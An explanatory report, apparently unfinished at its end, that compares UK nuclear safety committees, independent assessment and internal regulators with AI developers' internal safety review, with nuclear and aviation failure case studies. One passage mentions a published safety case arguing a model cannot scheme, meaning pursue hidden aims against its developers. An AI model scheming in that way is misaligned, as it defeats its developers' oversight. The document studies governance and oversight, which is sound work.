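# Nuclear safety committees and independent assessment as models for AI developers' internal safety review

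## Why compare a nuclear operator's safety review with an AI developer's?

The operator of a British nuclear site must consult a nuclear safety committee on questions of nuclear safety. The committee is a group of experienced people, at least one of them independent of the company's operation. It is one of several ways operators question their own safety decisions before acting on them. Engineers who had no part in writing a safety argument also check it in detail, which the industry calls independent nuclear safety assessment. Operators usually also keep an internal regulator, a team separate from the managers who run the site, which inspects the site and can take a concern to the board.

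The companies that build the most capable AI systems have set up bodies with similar-sounding duties. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both agreed in late 2026 to let outside assessors work inside them.

Nuclear operators and AI developers are worth comparing because the people who best understand a reactor or a large AI model work for the company that makes money by running it. An outside regulator cannot close this gap in knowledge by inspecting everything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI expertise sits mostly inside the companies, that developers learn about their systems before anyone else, and that some of what they know would be hard to convey even if they had a duty to share it. The Office for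 Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, has a milder form of the same problem. Its guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), says that confidence in an operator's internal challenge helps ONR target its limited resources better.

The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had when Schuett (2023) wrote *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* all included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause would cost the company a lot of money, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate, and may not realize that this is influencing them. A board of directors is not much better placed than a regulator to catch this, because its outside members work part-time and rely on executives for information. Schuett's example is the OpenAI board that dismissed the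 chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. He adds that many details were not public and that nobody can say what an internal audit team would have changed.

Internal challenge is meant to avoid both difficulties by giving an insider's access to people who do not have to deliver the project. The same company still pays them, which is an obvious weakness.

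### What the reviewers review

In the UK, the company that holds a nuclear site licence (the licensee) is legally responsible for safety on the site. The licence comes with 36 standard licence conditions (LCs), which are reproduced in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). LC 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, the documents that justify safety from design and construction through operation to decommissioning.

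Buhl and colleagues give a more general definition that works for both industries. They define a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. It has four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all of this holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone convincingly argues otherwise. Good test results and a list of procedures the engineers followed are therefore not a safety case on their own.

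Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for an AI model, though they do not claim it would be sound. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the system. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. If actual improvements exceed that allowance, the case lapses and the developer must write another.

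A frontier developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A safety case also has to include an explanation of why following the framework would keep the risk acceptable, which the framework itself may omit.

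### Advice, challenge, decision and regulation

People who discuss safety review often confuse four jobs: advice, independent challenge, decision and regulation. Suppose a coach firm has a full coach booked over a mountain road on an icy morning. The firm's mechanic advises the depot manager on which tyres to fit and helps plan the route, but may badly want the trip to go ahead after spending half the night getting the coach ready. A colleague from another depot, who did no work on the coach and gains nothing from the fares, provides independent challenge. The colleague asks the manager to show why those tyres will hold on that gradient, and does not accept "they were fine last year" as an answer. The manager decides whether the coach leaves, and is accountable if it slides off the road. A government vehicle inspector, acting as regulator, will see very few of the country's coaches that day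 but can order this one off the road whatever the manager thinks.

In the ONR guide's formal definition, to challenge a plan or decision that could affect nuclear safety is to "question and require explanation and/or justification" for it. The guide defines an independent challenge capability as one or more functions to which the company appoints people to provide structured, formal challenge. ONR also wants every employee to feel able to speak up, but it does not count a general willingness to do so as a substitute for people whose job is to challenge.

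Independence means freedom from conditions that threaten a reviewer's ability to do the job without bias. Reviewers can show it by having no direct line-management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea or decision. ONR adds that they must know enough to test the reasoning. This matters for AI because a complete outsider may easily meet the criteria for independence but be unable to follow the argument.

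ONR defines advice mainly by contrast with independent challenge, calling it "a separate activity which complements, but is different in nature to, independent challenge". It explains that advisers are often not independent, because they may be responsible for the activity or have a stake in it. There is nothing wrong with that, and good advice leaves fewer bad proposals for the challengers to catch. But ONR wants a clear separation between the people who support line managers and the people who challenge them, in different teams if necessary.

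Neither job takes the decision away from management, which keeps the primary responsibility for nuclear safety. Regulation differs from all three because it comes from outside and has legal force. Under the licence conditions, ONR can issue directions and require the licensee to obtain its approval or consent. For example, ONR can specify that a licensee needs its consent before bringing nuclear material for a new installation onto the site for the first time. ONR can also withdraw its consent later.

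LC 13 has the licensee refer matters to its nuclear safety committee for "consideration and advice", so the committee's formal role is advisory. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation also requires a membership able to advise "authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently", and its inspectors expect the committee to challenge the licensee as well. Knowing that an AI company describes its committee as "advisory" is therefore much less informative than knowing who sits on it, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone has to answer their questions.

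### How the comparison reached AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after accidents in other sectors shook confidence in the older approach of checking a design against fixed rules, and it reached frontier AI in earnest in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four kinds of argument a developer might make: that its systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop them, that they can be trusted to behave, or that credible AI advisers vouch for them. They pointed to ONR's published assessment principles as a model for telling developers in advance how reviewers will judge a case. They also worried that reviewers tend not to notice what a case leaves out, and proposed that outside experts write a rival "risk case"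 arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That objection counts against risk cases but doesn't resolve the worry that reviewers miss omissions.

Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a review process inside the developer. One team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and senior leaders then decide. This is probably the closest of the early AI proposals to nuclear practice, since it separates author, reviewer and decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues also noted that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical research to show it.

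A second approach came from banking and corporate governance. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied to AI companies a model that most listed companies use. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line, typically risk and compliance staff, helps the first and also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their work. From public information, the AI research laboratories did not seem to have adopted the model. Schuett's follow-up paper on internal audit (first posted in 2023, revised in 2024) found that frontier developers also seemed to lack a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. He found no high-quality studies of whether the three-lines model reduces risk, and he reported critics' complaint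 that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

The three lines do not correspond exactly to ONR's terms. The second line both helps and challenges, two roles that ONR tries to keep separate. The third line is independent, but it usually judges whether the company's risk management works in general. An auditor can report that the review process is sound without judging whether next month's model is safe to release, whereas a nuclear assessor has to judge the particular safety case.

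Feakins and colleagues report that by 2026 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written safety cases into their frameworks. They think, however, that AI safety cases have drifted from those used in engineering, because AI cases mostly argue at the point of release that testers could not find a problem, whereas an engineer would expect the argument to begin with design. Google DeepMind also published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Outside researchers could review this case only because the company had made it public. Their account, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), warns that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that a developer writes about its own system.

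Assurance about the companies themselves lagged behind assurance about their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were commissioning outside tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, but found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who does the assessing, so a company could use an internal team, an outside firm or both.

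### What nobody seems to have compared

Very little seems to have been written on whether a nuclear licensee's internal challenge would suit an AI company, despite how much AI governance borrows from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They cover the early history of the bomb, arms races and deterrence, international bodies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation come closest because they deal with safety culture, incident reporting and regulators' powers, but Hatz's account of them does not mention operators' safety committees. A direct comparison may exist outside that review. Unless one is found, most of the pairings below between a nuclear body and an AI body are new arguments and deserve caution.

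Hatz makes a good case that an analogy can be worth pursuing even where it fails, since we learn something by finding out that a nuclear practice would not work for AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that if none of the relevant techniques transfer from the older industries, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason for AI developers to adopt safety cases. The same must hold for committees and internal regulators.

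So the comparison has to be about particular features, and three are concrete enough to check. The first is whether the body that reviews safety decisions includes people independent of the company's operation, as LC 13 requires of a nuclear safety committee. The second is whether the people who assess a safety case had no part in producing it. The third is whether significant changes need sign-off. ONR looks for arrangements under which the internal regulator must agree before a licensee takes a significant step, such as commissioning new plant or returning plant to service. The industry calls the point where work stops for this agreement a hold point, and the question for an AI developer is which steps, if any, have one.

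## How does a UK nuclear site challenge its own safety decisions?

The standard licence conditions name only one of the three kinds of internal challenge, the nuclear safety committee. LC 14, on safety cases, does not require the assessor to be independent, but ONR's guidance is that a licensee needs an appropriate level of independent challenge to show that its assessment arrangements are adequate. No condition mentions an internal regulator either, but ONR would "ordinarily expect" a licensee to have one or, failing that, another function that can do similar work.

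Independent assessment and internal regulation still have some indirect legal force. LC 14 and LC 22, which covers changes to existing plant, both require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements", in the wording of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). If a licensee's own procedure requires an independent assessor to review a certain kind of change, a manager who skips the assessor has presumably failed to implement the arrangements, which would breach the licence. In practice, challenge has not always worked as it should under the guidance from ONR and the industry.

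### The committee that the licence requires

Most licence conditions set a goal and leave the licensee to work out how to meet it, but LC 13 is more specific. The licensee must appoint at least seven committee members, including at least one who is independent of its operation, and at least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one (LC 13(4)). A committee of six insiders and one outsider would therefore comply, but it could not meet without the outsider. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Licence Condition LC 13* (latest issue March 2026), allows internal members to send a deputy, but deputies should not count towards the quorum.

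A licensee cannot form the committee until ONR has approved its terms of reference, and cannot change those terms without ONR's approval (LC 13(2) and (3)). The licensee appoints members without ONR's prior approval, but must then immediately send ONR their names, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience. If ONR tells the licensee that it disagrees with an appointment, that person cannot stay on the committee (LC 13(5)).

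LC 13(6) requires the members to be competent as a group to consider any matter likely to come before them, so a specialist in human error need not understand earthquake calculations if another member does. ONR expects the mix of expertise to change as a site moves from design through construction and operation to decommissioning, because a committee chosen to advise on pouring concrete may know little about dismantling a contaminated building.

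Under LC 13(1), the licensee must refer a matter to the committee if another licence condition, or the licensee's own procedures under that condition, require it. The most safety-significant changes to plant are an example. ONR can add particular documents, such as a site's emergency plan, or particular matters affecting safety, such as a decommissioning programme. The licensee can also refer anything else it thinks fit. ONR expects the terms of reference to include all the relevant matters from the start, including safety cases, so that it rarely has to use its power to add more.

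The licensee keeps a schedule of upcoming papers and decides which are for advice and which are only for information. Members do not give formal advice on information papers, so a licensee could in principle avoid formal advice on an awkward subject by labelling the paper as information. To prevent this, ONR wants the licensee to submit the schedule to the committee for advice. It also wants the licensee's periodic reviews of the committee to cover the criteria for sorting papers.

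Committee members may consider or advise on a matter only during a properly constituted meeting (LC 13(7)), so a manager cannot consult a few sympathetic members privately and present their opinions as the committee's advice. Within 14 days of each meeting, the licensee must send ONR a full and accurate record of everything the members discussed (LC 13(8)). It must also supply copies of any meeting papers ONR specifies (LC 13(9)).

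If the licensee intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons (LC 13(10)). ONR counts a comment as advice only if ignoring it could have a significant adverse effect on nuclear safety, immediately or later, or could put the licensee in breach of its licence conditions. A remark that a presentation was hard to follow, for example, goes into the minutes as a point to consider, and the licensee can set it aside without notifying anyone. This definition gives a licensee some room to argue that an unwelcome comment was never advice, but the 14-day rule limits that room because ONR will see the comment in the minutes.

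When a safety proposal is too urgent to wait for a committee meeting, LC 13(11) lets a licensee get advice by a quicker route, provided that the committee has considered the procedure and ONR has approved it. Any change to the procedure needs the same two steps (LC 13(12)). ONR wants the licensee to consult as many members as practicable, including an independent one where possible, to inform ONR as soon as it can, and to bring the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. The need will usually arise from an incident on the site. ONR rules out using the quicker route for operational or commercial convenience, which a licensee could be tempted to do when a shutdown is costing it money.

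### What the committee is not for

A nuclear safety committee advises on safety cases, but management decides whether to accept them. ONR says that a licensee should not require the committee to agree, endorse or approve anything, and inspectors check the terms of reference for wording of that kind. The committee may advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that management reject it, or it may recommend approval.

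ONR's stated reason is that a duty to approve could undermine the committee's purely advisory role, which is close to circular on its own. The fuller reason appears to be that ONR wants management to remain responsible for safety. If the committee approved safety cases, managers whose plant failed could cite the approval in their defence. Committee members would also have their own earlier decision to defend when they next reviewed the plant.

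The law on directors' liability supports this reading. Stenhoff (2023), in *Corporate Governance for Safety*, a guide for ONR inspectors, explains that prosecutors can charge an individual director when a health and safety offence results from that director's neglect. Recent case law has confirmed that directors cannot avoid the charge by arranging the business so that they stay ignorant of the problem. Stenhoff also wants it to be clear how the committee's advice reaches the board or senior management. ONR looks for a line of communication from the committee's chair to them, and for feedback to the chair on what they did with the advice.

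The committee does not carry out the independent nuclear safety assessment either. ONR says it should have no direct responsibility for assessing, checking or peer-reviewing the submissions it receives. Its members should take a wider view of the organisation, including staffing plans, outsourcing, the supply chain, the safety culture and the cumulative effect of reorganisations. For example, a committee that reads the staffing plans should notice if the site has lost a third of its experienced maintenance staff in three years, which an engineer assessing the safety case for a new valve would have no particular reason to notice.

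ONR acknowledges that compliance with LC 13 is weak evidence that a committee is effective. A committee can have the right number of members and send its minutes on time even if nobody asks a difficult question. ONR therefore lets inspectors sit in on meetings as well as read the minutes. It also expects the licensee to have people independent of the committee periodically review its work, including attendance, preparation, chairing and the quality of debate. A licensee may also invite a member of another licensee's committee to observe a meeting and compare the two committees.

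### The approval of Sizewell C's committee

Sizewell C is a nuclear power station project on the Suffolk coast. Its site licence came into force on 7 May 2024, and the next day the company asked ONR to approve its committee's terms of reference. It could do this so quickly because a "shadow" committee had been meeting, outside the licensing regime, since July 2019. The shadow committee took its terms from Hinkley Point C, a sister project in Somerset, and the two committees had largely the same members.

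ONR's *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025) describes how the regulator decided to approve the terms. Inspectors had watched part of one shadow meeting in June 2020 and found that the members had read the papers and asked challenging questions. In early 2022 they interviewed a sample of members, including independent ones, and reviewed how the company had assessed members' competence. ONR chose not to examine the committee's operation again when it reassessed the licence application in 2023 and 2024, though it kept reading the minutes. It then judged the new terms mainly by how they differed from Hinkley Point C's, which it had approved in 2018.

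Most of the changes were trivial, such as a new company name. Two came from an agreement among the shareholders. The first lets non-executive directors appointed by the shareholders receive the committee's papers and observe its meetings. The second says the committee cannot decide "reserved matters", as defined in the shareholders' agreement. ONR accepted the second change after satisfying itself that these matters were commercial and financial, and that shareholders would not decide questions of nuclear safety. About the observers, it said only that it did not think they would affect the committee's proper functioning. That may be right, but a member might well speak less freely about an expensive safety problem with the owners' representatives in the room.

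The company proposed ten members, including the chair and five independent members, which is well above the legal minimum. ONR found them all highly qualified, with long experience in the nuclear industry or its regulation. ONR's general guidance on challenge suggests that people from other industries can bring a more diverse view, but its report on Sizewell C does not mention this.

The urgent-proposal procedure needed a separate approval because LC 13(11) requires the committee to consider it first, and under the licence the committee could not exist until ONR had approved its terms. The company planned to put the procedure to the committee's first meeting after licensing and then write to ONR again.

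### Independent nuclear safety assessment

ONR expects an independent nuclear safety assessment of every new safety case and of any change to an existing one that may affect nuclear safety, with more effort where more is at stake. Some companies call this independent peer review. ONR accepts assessors who work in a dedicated team or who assess cases part-time alongside another job in the company, but while assessing they should report to somebody who is not responsible for delivering the project.

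ONR also gives peer review of safety cases as an example of nuclear safety *advice*, which need not be independent. A company could therefore ask a knowledgeable colleague on the same project to peer-review a case and get useful comments, but it could not count them as independent challenge.

The industry has its own voluntary guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), whose current issue dates from March 2025. The forum brings together senior executives from every company with a UK nuclear site licence. The guide treats the review of safety documents as one part of a broader oversight function that also inspects sites. Reviewing documents takes different skills from inspecting plant or watching people at work, and some companies give the two jobs to different groups. A company that lacks a specialist can hire one from outside, but it needs to know enough itself to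 specify the work and judge the result.

ONR's *LC22*, the inspection guide to changes on existing plant (April 2026), is the closest thing to a single checklist for assessors, because it lists what the case for a change should cover. The case must show that the equipment will perform as claimed in normal operation and in fault conditions. It must also address whether the change could make other equipment less reliable, including during installation, and whether operators can realistically do what the case relies on them to do. Inspectors also look at whether the case considers combined effects, such as a single cause that disables several systems at once.

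An assessor can confirm that every calculation in a safety case is right and still miss the main problem. The Safety DirectorsForum considers it fundamental that assessors can ask the right questions, not just confirm the answers to questions the author chose. To deal with the risk of omissions, which also worried Clymer and colleagues, nuclear sites rely on the assessor's experience and have other people look at the same decision from different positions.

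The assessor grades each finding by significance and sends the draft report to the responsible managers for comment. The company records the findings and the replies. Someone later checks that the agreed actions were completed and produced the intended improvement. The forum recommends that companies agree in advance how an assessor can escalate a finding that a manager rejects or ignores.

Timing can unintentionally weaken the assessment. The forum suggests that the assessor and the project agree when the assessment report is due and which governance meeting will consider it. It also acknowledges that the oversight function does not control when the safety case arrives. If the safety case is finished three weeks late and the meeting date does not change, the assessor has three weeks less to assess it.

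### The internal regulator

An assessor usually becomes involved when someone produces or changes a safety case, but the internal regulator works all the time. Companies call it various names, including Independent Nuclear Assurance and Independent Oversight. Its staff inspect plant (sometimes unannounced), investigate incidents, audit procedures, and sit in on management meetings to see whether anyone raises challenges. ONR expects the internal regulator to be free to examine any subject in the interest of nuclear safety, and wants challenge to extend to the boardroom.

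The Safety Directors Forum recommends a written mandate, endorsed by someone as senior as the chair of the board or the chief executive. The mandate should let the team choose its own subjects without undue pressure, go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything, within the company's normal site rules. The company should write down any exclusions and have them approved at the same senior level. The team typically plans its work in detail for one year and in outline for three to five years, and keeps some capacity free for unplanned work. The forum suggests that the company consider showing the draft programme to the nuclear safety committee for advice.

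ONR looks for a direct reporting line from the internal regulator to the most senior nuclear safety director, and through that person to the board. The forum adds a route to the chief executive or a nominated board member for the "highly unusual" case in which the team cannot resolve a serious concern through the normal chain. This extra route is valuable because the team would otherwise depend heavily on one director's willingness to pass bad news to the board.

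ONR suggests that licensees set up a process in which the internal regulator sends management a letter of safety concern and management must reply formally. If management decides not to act, the reply should record why. The letter makes it difficult for a manager to leave the problem unresolved through inaction, and it leaves a named person's reasons on file for anyone who investigates later, but it does not force anyone to fix the problem. The internal regulator can also advise management to halt an activity.

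Internal regulators have more power at a hold point, where ONR expects a step such as a return to service to wait for the internal regulator's agreement, which the industry calls "concurrence". In the Safety Directors Forum's description, the assessor forms a view on whether the evidence supports the intended decision, and the responsible manager takes that view into account but remains ultimately responsible for deciding. This sounds more like strong advice than the veto that ONR's wording suggests.

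The difference may be smaller in practice, because the effect of a refusal depends on the company's own procedures. If they require the internal regulator's agreement before a reactor restarts, a manager who restarts it without that agreement has broken the company's arrangements and perhaps its licence. If they require the manager only to consider the internal regulator's view, the manager can restart the reactor despite a refusal. An outsider would have to read the procedures to find out which kind of hold point a company has.

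The internal regulator's staff can give advice, but the forum warns that they must not become part of the process they oversee. Someone who recently helped make a decision should pass its oversight to a colleague. The forum also encourages larger companies to move staff between oversight and operational jobs, so that they do not become stale or lose credibility with the people they inspect. This conflicts with the advice to keep oversight separate, because an inspector who expects to return to operations soon may be inspecting a future boss.

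The internal regulator's influence depends mostly on the board. The forum says that how much directors want and value independent challenge directly affects the function's success, and it advises the team not to push a company towards excellence if the company aspires only to compliance. Even a board that cares mainly about money has a reason to want an internal regulator that ONR respects. ONR can give permissions more flexibly when it trusts a licensee's internal regulator, and when it does not, the licensee can expect closer scrutiny and possibly delays.

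### How LC 22 decides the amount of scrutiny

LC 22 requires the licensee to classify changes by their safety significance, because putting every change through the full process would stop work on the site and make the important changes hard to pick out from the trivial ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs, replacements, temporary changes and changes to safety-related software. ONR gives inspectors a scheme with four categories, and a licensee can use its own version.

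| Category | What the change could do if badly conceived or carried out | ONR's usual involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Substantially increase radiological risk, with a significant hazard off the site (for example, a dose above 5 millisieverts) | Usually approves the change beforehand |
| 2/B | Cause a significant but less serious increase in hazard, mostly on the site | Receives notice under established procedures |
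| 3/C | Create a minor hazard inside a building, with no significant increase in risk | Normally none |
| 4/D | Have no effect on nuclear safety beyond the immediate work area | None |

A change's category should depend on its unmitigated consequence, meaning what would happen if the change went wrong and no safety system or person intervened. Otherwise a licensee could put almost any change into a low category by citing its backup systems, even though the change itself might damage them. ONR allows a limited exception for proven safety systems that the change and its installation clearly would not affect.

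### An illustrative example: new cooling pumps

This example is invented, but its steps follow ONR's guidance. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep water moving past it. One power station has four of these pumps, and any two are enough. Their motor controls are so old that nobody makes spare parts. An engineer on the project team proposes new motors with digital controllers, which contractors would fit during the next planned shutdown. She writes a paper that explains the problem, divides the work into stages, and argues that the reactor will remain safe. She also drafts changes to the existing safety case.

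The project manager suggests Category 2/B, because a separate emergency system would cool the fuel if all four pumps stopped. But he has to categorise the change as if no other system would help. Uncooled fuel could overheat and release radioactive material beyond the site fence, which puts the change in Category 1/A. He cannot use the exception for unaffected safety systems, because the emergency system shares an electrical supply with the new motors. He then considers splitting the work into four small changes, one for each pump, but ONR's inspectors check for this. If a project does need stages, the licensee should still assess the overall effect, in one master proposal if necessary.

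A second engineer verifies the paper by repeating the main calculations and checking the drawings, and he corrects two figures. The licensee's design authority, the group responsible for understanding how the plant's design keeps it safe, also reviews the proposal and is satisfied with it.

The independent assessor, who had no part in the project, notices that the paper treats a failure of all four pumps as very unlikely because the pumps are separate. That was reasonable with the old controls, but all four new controllers run the same software, so one fault could stop every pump at once. The verifier missed this because the calculations were correct for the assumption he had been given. The assessor records a significant finding. The author replies that the supplier has tested the software thoroughly, and she answers that testing cannot rule out a fault that nobody thought to test for. The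 author redesigns the change so that two of the pumps have simple hard-wired controls with no software. This revision has its own category and verification, and the assessor closes her finding only after she has read the new analysis.

The nuclear safety committee receives the revised paper together with the assessor's report. Its members do not repeat her work. One of the independent members asks how many other changes the operators will have to get used to after the same shutdown and is told there are eleven. The committee advises the licensee not to restart the reactor until every shift has practised a controller failure on the training simulator. The site director accepts the advice. If he had decided to reject it, the licensee would have had to notify ONR and explain why.

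ONR assesses the submission only after the internal reviews are finished, because it expects the licensee's programme to leave time for its assessment then. Under LC 22 it can require the licensee to get its consent before moving from one stage of the work to the next, and can order a halt at any point. In this case it agrees to the change, and the contractors begin. A quality plan for the installation lists each hold point and who can release it.

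Two days before the planned restart, an inspector from the internal regulator walks round the plant. She finds a temporary cable that contractors used to bypass an alarm, and a maintenance schedule that still describes the old motors, so she declines to agree to the restart. The site director is unhappy because each extra day costs the company a great deal of electricity sales, but its procedure does not let him release the hold point without her agreement. The contractors remove the cable and reconnect the alarm, the maintenance planners correct the schedule, and she checks both before agreeing. If ONR has specified under LC 30 that the reactor needs its consent to start up after a periodic shutdown, the licensee must have that consent as well. The site director then makes the decision to restart.

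The project team still has to finish updating the drawings, training material and other records to match the modified plant. ONR's inspectors monitor how many changes at a site are physically complete but still awaiting this formal close-out. A large number can indicate wider problems with training or the company's management controls.

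## Has internal challenge in the nuclear industry worked?

British licensees have used internal challenge for decades, but nobody seems to have measured how many accidents it has prevented. The evidence on whether companies follow the rules is fairly good. There are also some well-documented failures, and a recent official complaint that nuclear sites have too much review.

### What the records can show

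ONR warns that compliance with LC 13 does not necessarily show that a committee is effective. Inspectors therefore look for signs of real debate, such as whether members avoid groupthink, whether the chair records disagreements, and how often internal members send a deputy. However, members can debate a safety case thoroughly and still overlook a fault in it.

ONR publishes summaries of its inspections, and its chief nuclear inspector reports every year on how much regulatory attention each site needs. Neither source isolates the effect of internal challenge. A site with a good committee may still need extra attention because its buildings are old. ONR does not appear to publish a count of the faults that committees, assessors and internal regulators have caught.

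Serious accidents are too rare for even a careful count to show whether internal challenge has worked. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Britain's 36 licensed sites had one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year. Britain would then have one about every 280 years on average. If good committees halved the risk, the interval would be about 560 years, and nobody could detect that difference from a few decades of records. Every licensee must have a committee, so there is also no comparison group. When a reviewer catches a fault, nobody can be sure that a later check would have missed it.

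Researchers have instead looked for what accidents have in common. *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024) summarises several such reviews. One covered 12 accidents and incidents and found recurring problems with oversight and scrutiny. Another covered 16 events and listed complacency and lack of oversight among the common contributors. This is some evidence that weak challenge is dangerous. But the researchers started from accidents, so they could not tell how many companies had equally weak oversight and no accident.

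The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel the prime minister set up to review nuclear regulation, reported that the UK nuclear industry's safety performance is consistently better than that of other high-hazard industries. Internal challenge may be part of the reason, but so may regulation by ONR, conservative engineering and well-trained operators.

The failures are more informative, because official investigators reconstructed who knew what and when.

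### Two failures at Sellafield

In the late 1990s, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran the Sellafield site in Cumbria, made fuel pellets from uranium and plutonium oxides for a Japanese electricity company. A laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet. Workers then measured about 200 pellets from each lot by hand as an extra quality check for the customer. Some workers found this tedious and copied the figures from an earlier lot's spreadsheet instead.

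In August 1999 a member of the plant's quality control team noticed that sets of figures matched. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, published its investigation in February 2000. Its inspectors traced falsified data back to 1996 and blamed poor supervision and the lack of a proper safety culture in the plant. They concluded that the fuel would be safe to use because the automatic measurements were sound.

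The people responsible for the second check were inventing its results, so an auditor who asked only whether workers had completed the check would have found a full set of records. To discover the fraud, someone had to compare the numbers in one lot with those in another. In a companion report on the management of the whole site, the Inspectorate found that BNFL lacked an effective independent system of inspection, audit and review. Auditors in such a system might have made these comparisons.

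The second failure was at Sellafield's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid. A pipe broke inside a sealed concrete cell. When staff found the leak with a camera on 19 April 2005, about 83 cubic metres of liquid containing roughly 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium had run onto the cell's steel-lined floor. The lining held, and the leak injured nobody. The company's board of inquiry thought the pipe might have started leaking in the summer of 2004 and had probably failed completely by January 2005.

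Operators had several ways to notice the leak. The floor drained to a sump with a level gauge, and samples from the sump had shown uranium. But the gauge was unreliable, and staff discounted the warnings. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, found a culture that condoned ignoring alarms and let faulty safety equipment become normal. The search began only after staff who account for nuclear material found a discrepancy in the quantities. Their job is to show that nobody has diverted plutonium, not to find leaks, but they had their own figures and did not rely on the operators' judgement of the gauge.

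An independent assessor could have questioned the design before the plant opened. The tank connected to the pipe hung from supports so that staff could weigh its contents. A change during design let the tank move more than originally intended, and nobody properly reassessed what years of movement would do to the metal. Once the plant was running, a committee that reviewed proposals had little chance of finding the leak, because staff had not noticed it and so had no reason to submit a proposal about it. The company pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions, and a court fined it £500,000 in 2006.

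### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, water containing boric acid leaked through cracks in fittings on top of the reactor vessel and ate through six inches of carbon steel. In March 2002 workers repairing one of the fittings found a hole the size of a football. Sugden reports that only three-eighths of an inch of stainless-steel lining remained to hold back the high-pressure coolant.

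The plant had review boards at both site and company level, as well as quality auditors. After the refuelling shutdown in 2000, the auditors praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning boric acid off the vessel head, although the engineers had left some of it there. The auditors were independent of the cleaning work, but they accepted the engineers' account of the result.

Boric acid also coated the air coolers, and rust-coloured particles clogged radiation monitor filters so quickly that staff had to keep changing them. Staff treated these clues as separate maintenance nuisances. The owner, FirstEnergy, later concluded that its managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator, which led the plant to accept deteriorating equipment.

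The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, did not do much better. Sugden cites the Commission's own finding that it had failed to put together information it had, or could have had, about the plant's safety performance. In 2001 the Commission asked plants of this type to inspect the fittings by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, planned for the following spring. Commission staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The Commission's inspector general found that they had done so largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy.

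This matters for internal challenge because reviewers inside a company are usually under more financial pressure than a regulator. The cost of a shutdown influenced the Commission even though it had legal power and its staff did not work for FirstEnergy. Internal reviewers work for the company and don't have that legal power.

### The adviser who did not read the safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that fuel had probably reached a very hot duct, and that poor design had left fuel and the duct close together for decades.

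The Nimrod had a recent safety case, written by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to find the danger. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, and treated the document as paperwork to confirm it.

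BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as complete in 2004 without disclosing that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified. QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read them, had never clarified its role, and had sent an inadequately briefed employee to the meeting where the customer accepted the work. QinetiQ still went on to support the sign-off.

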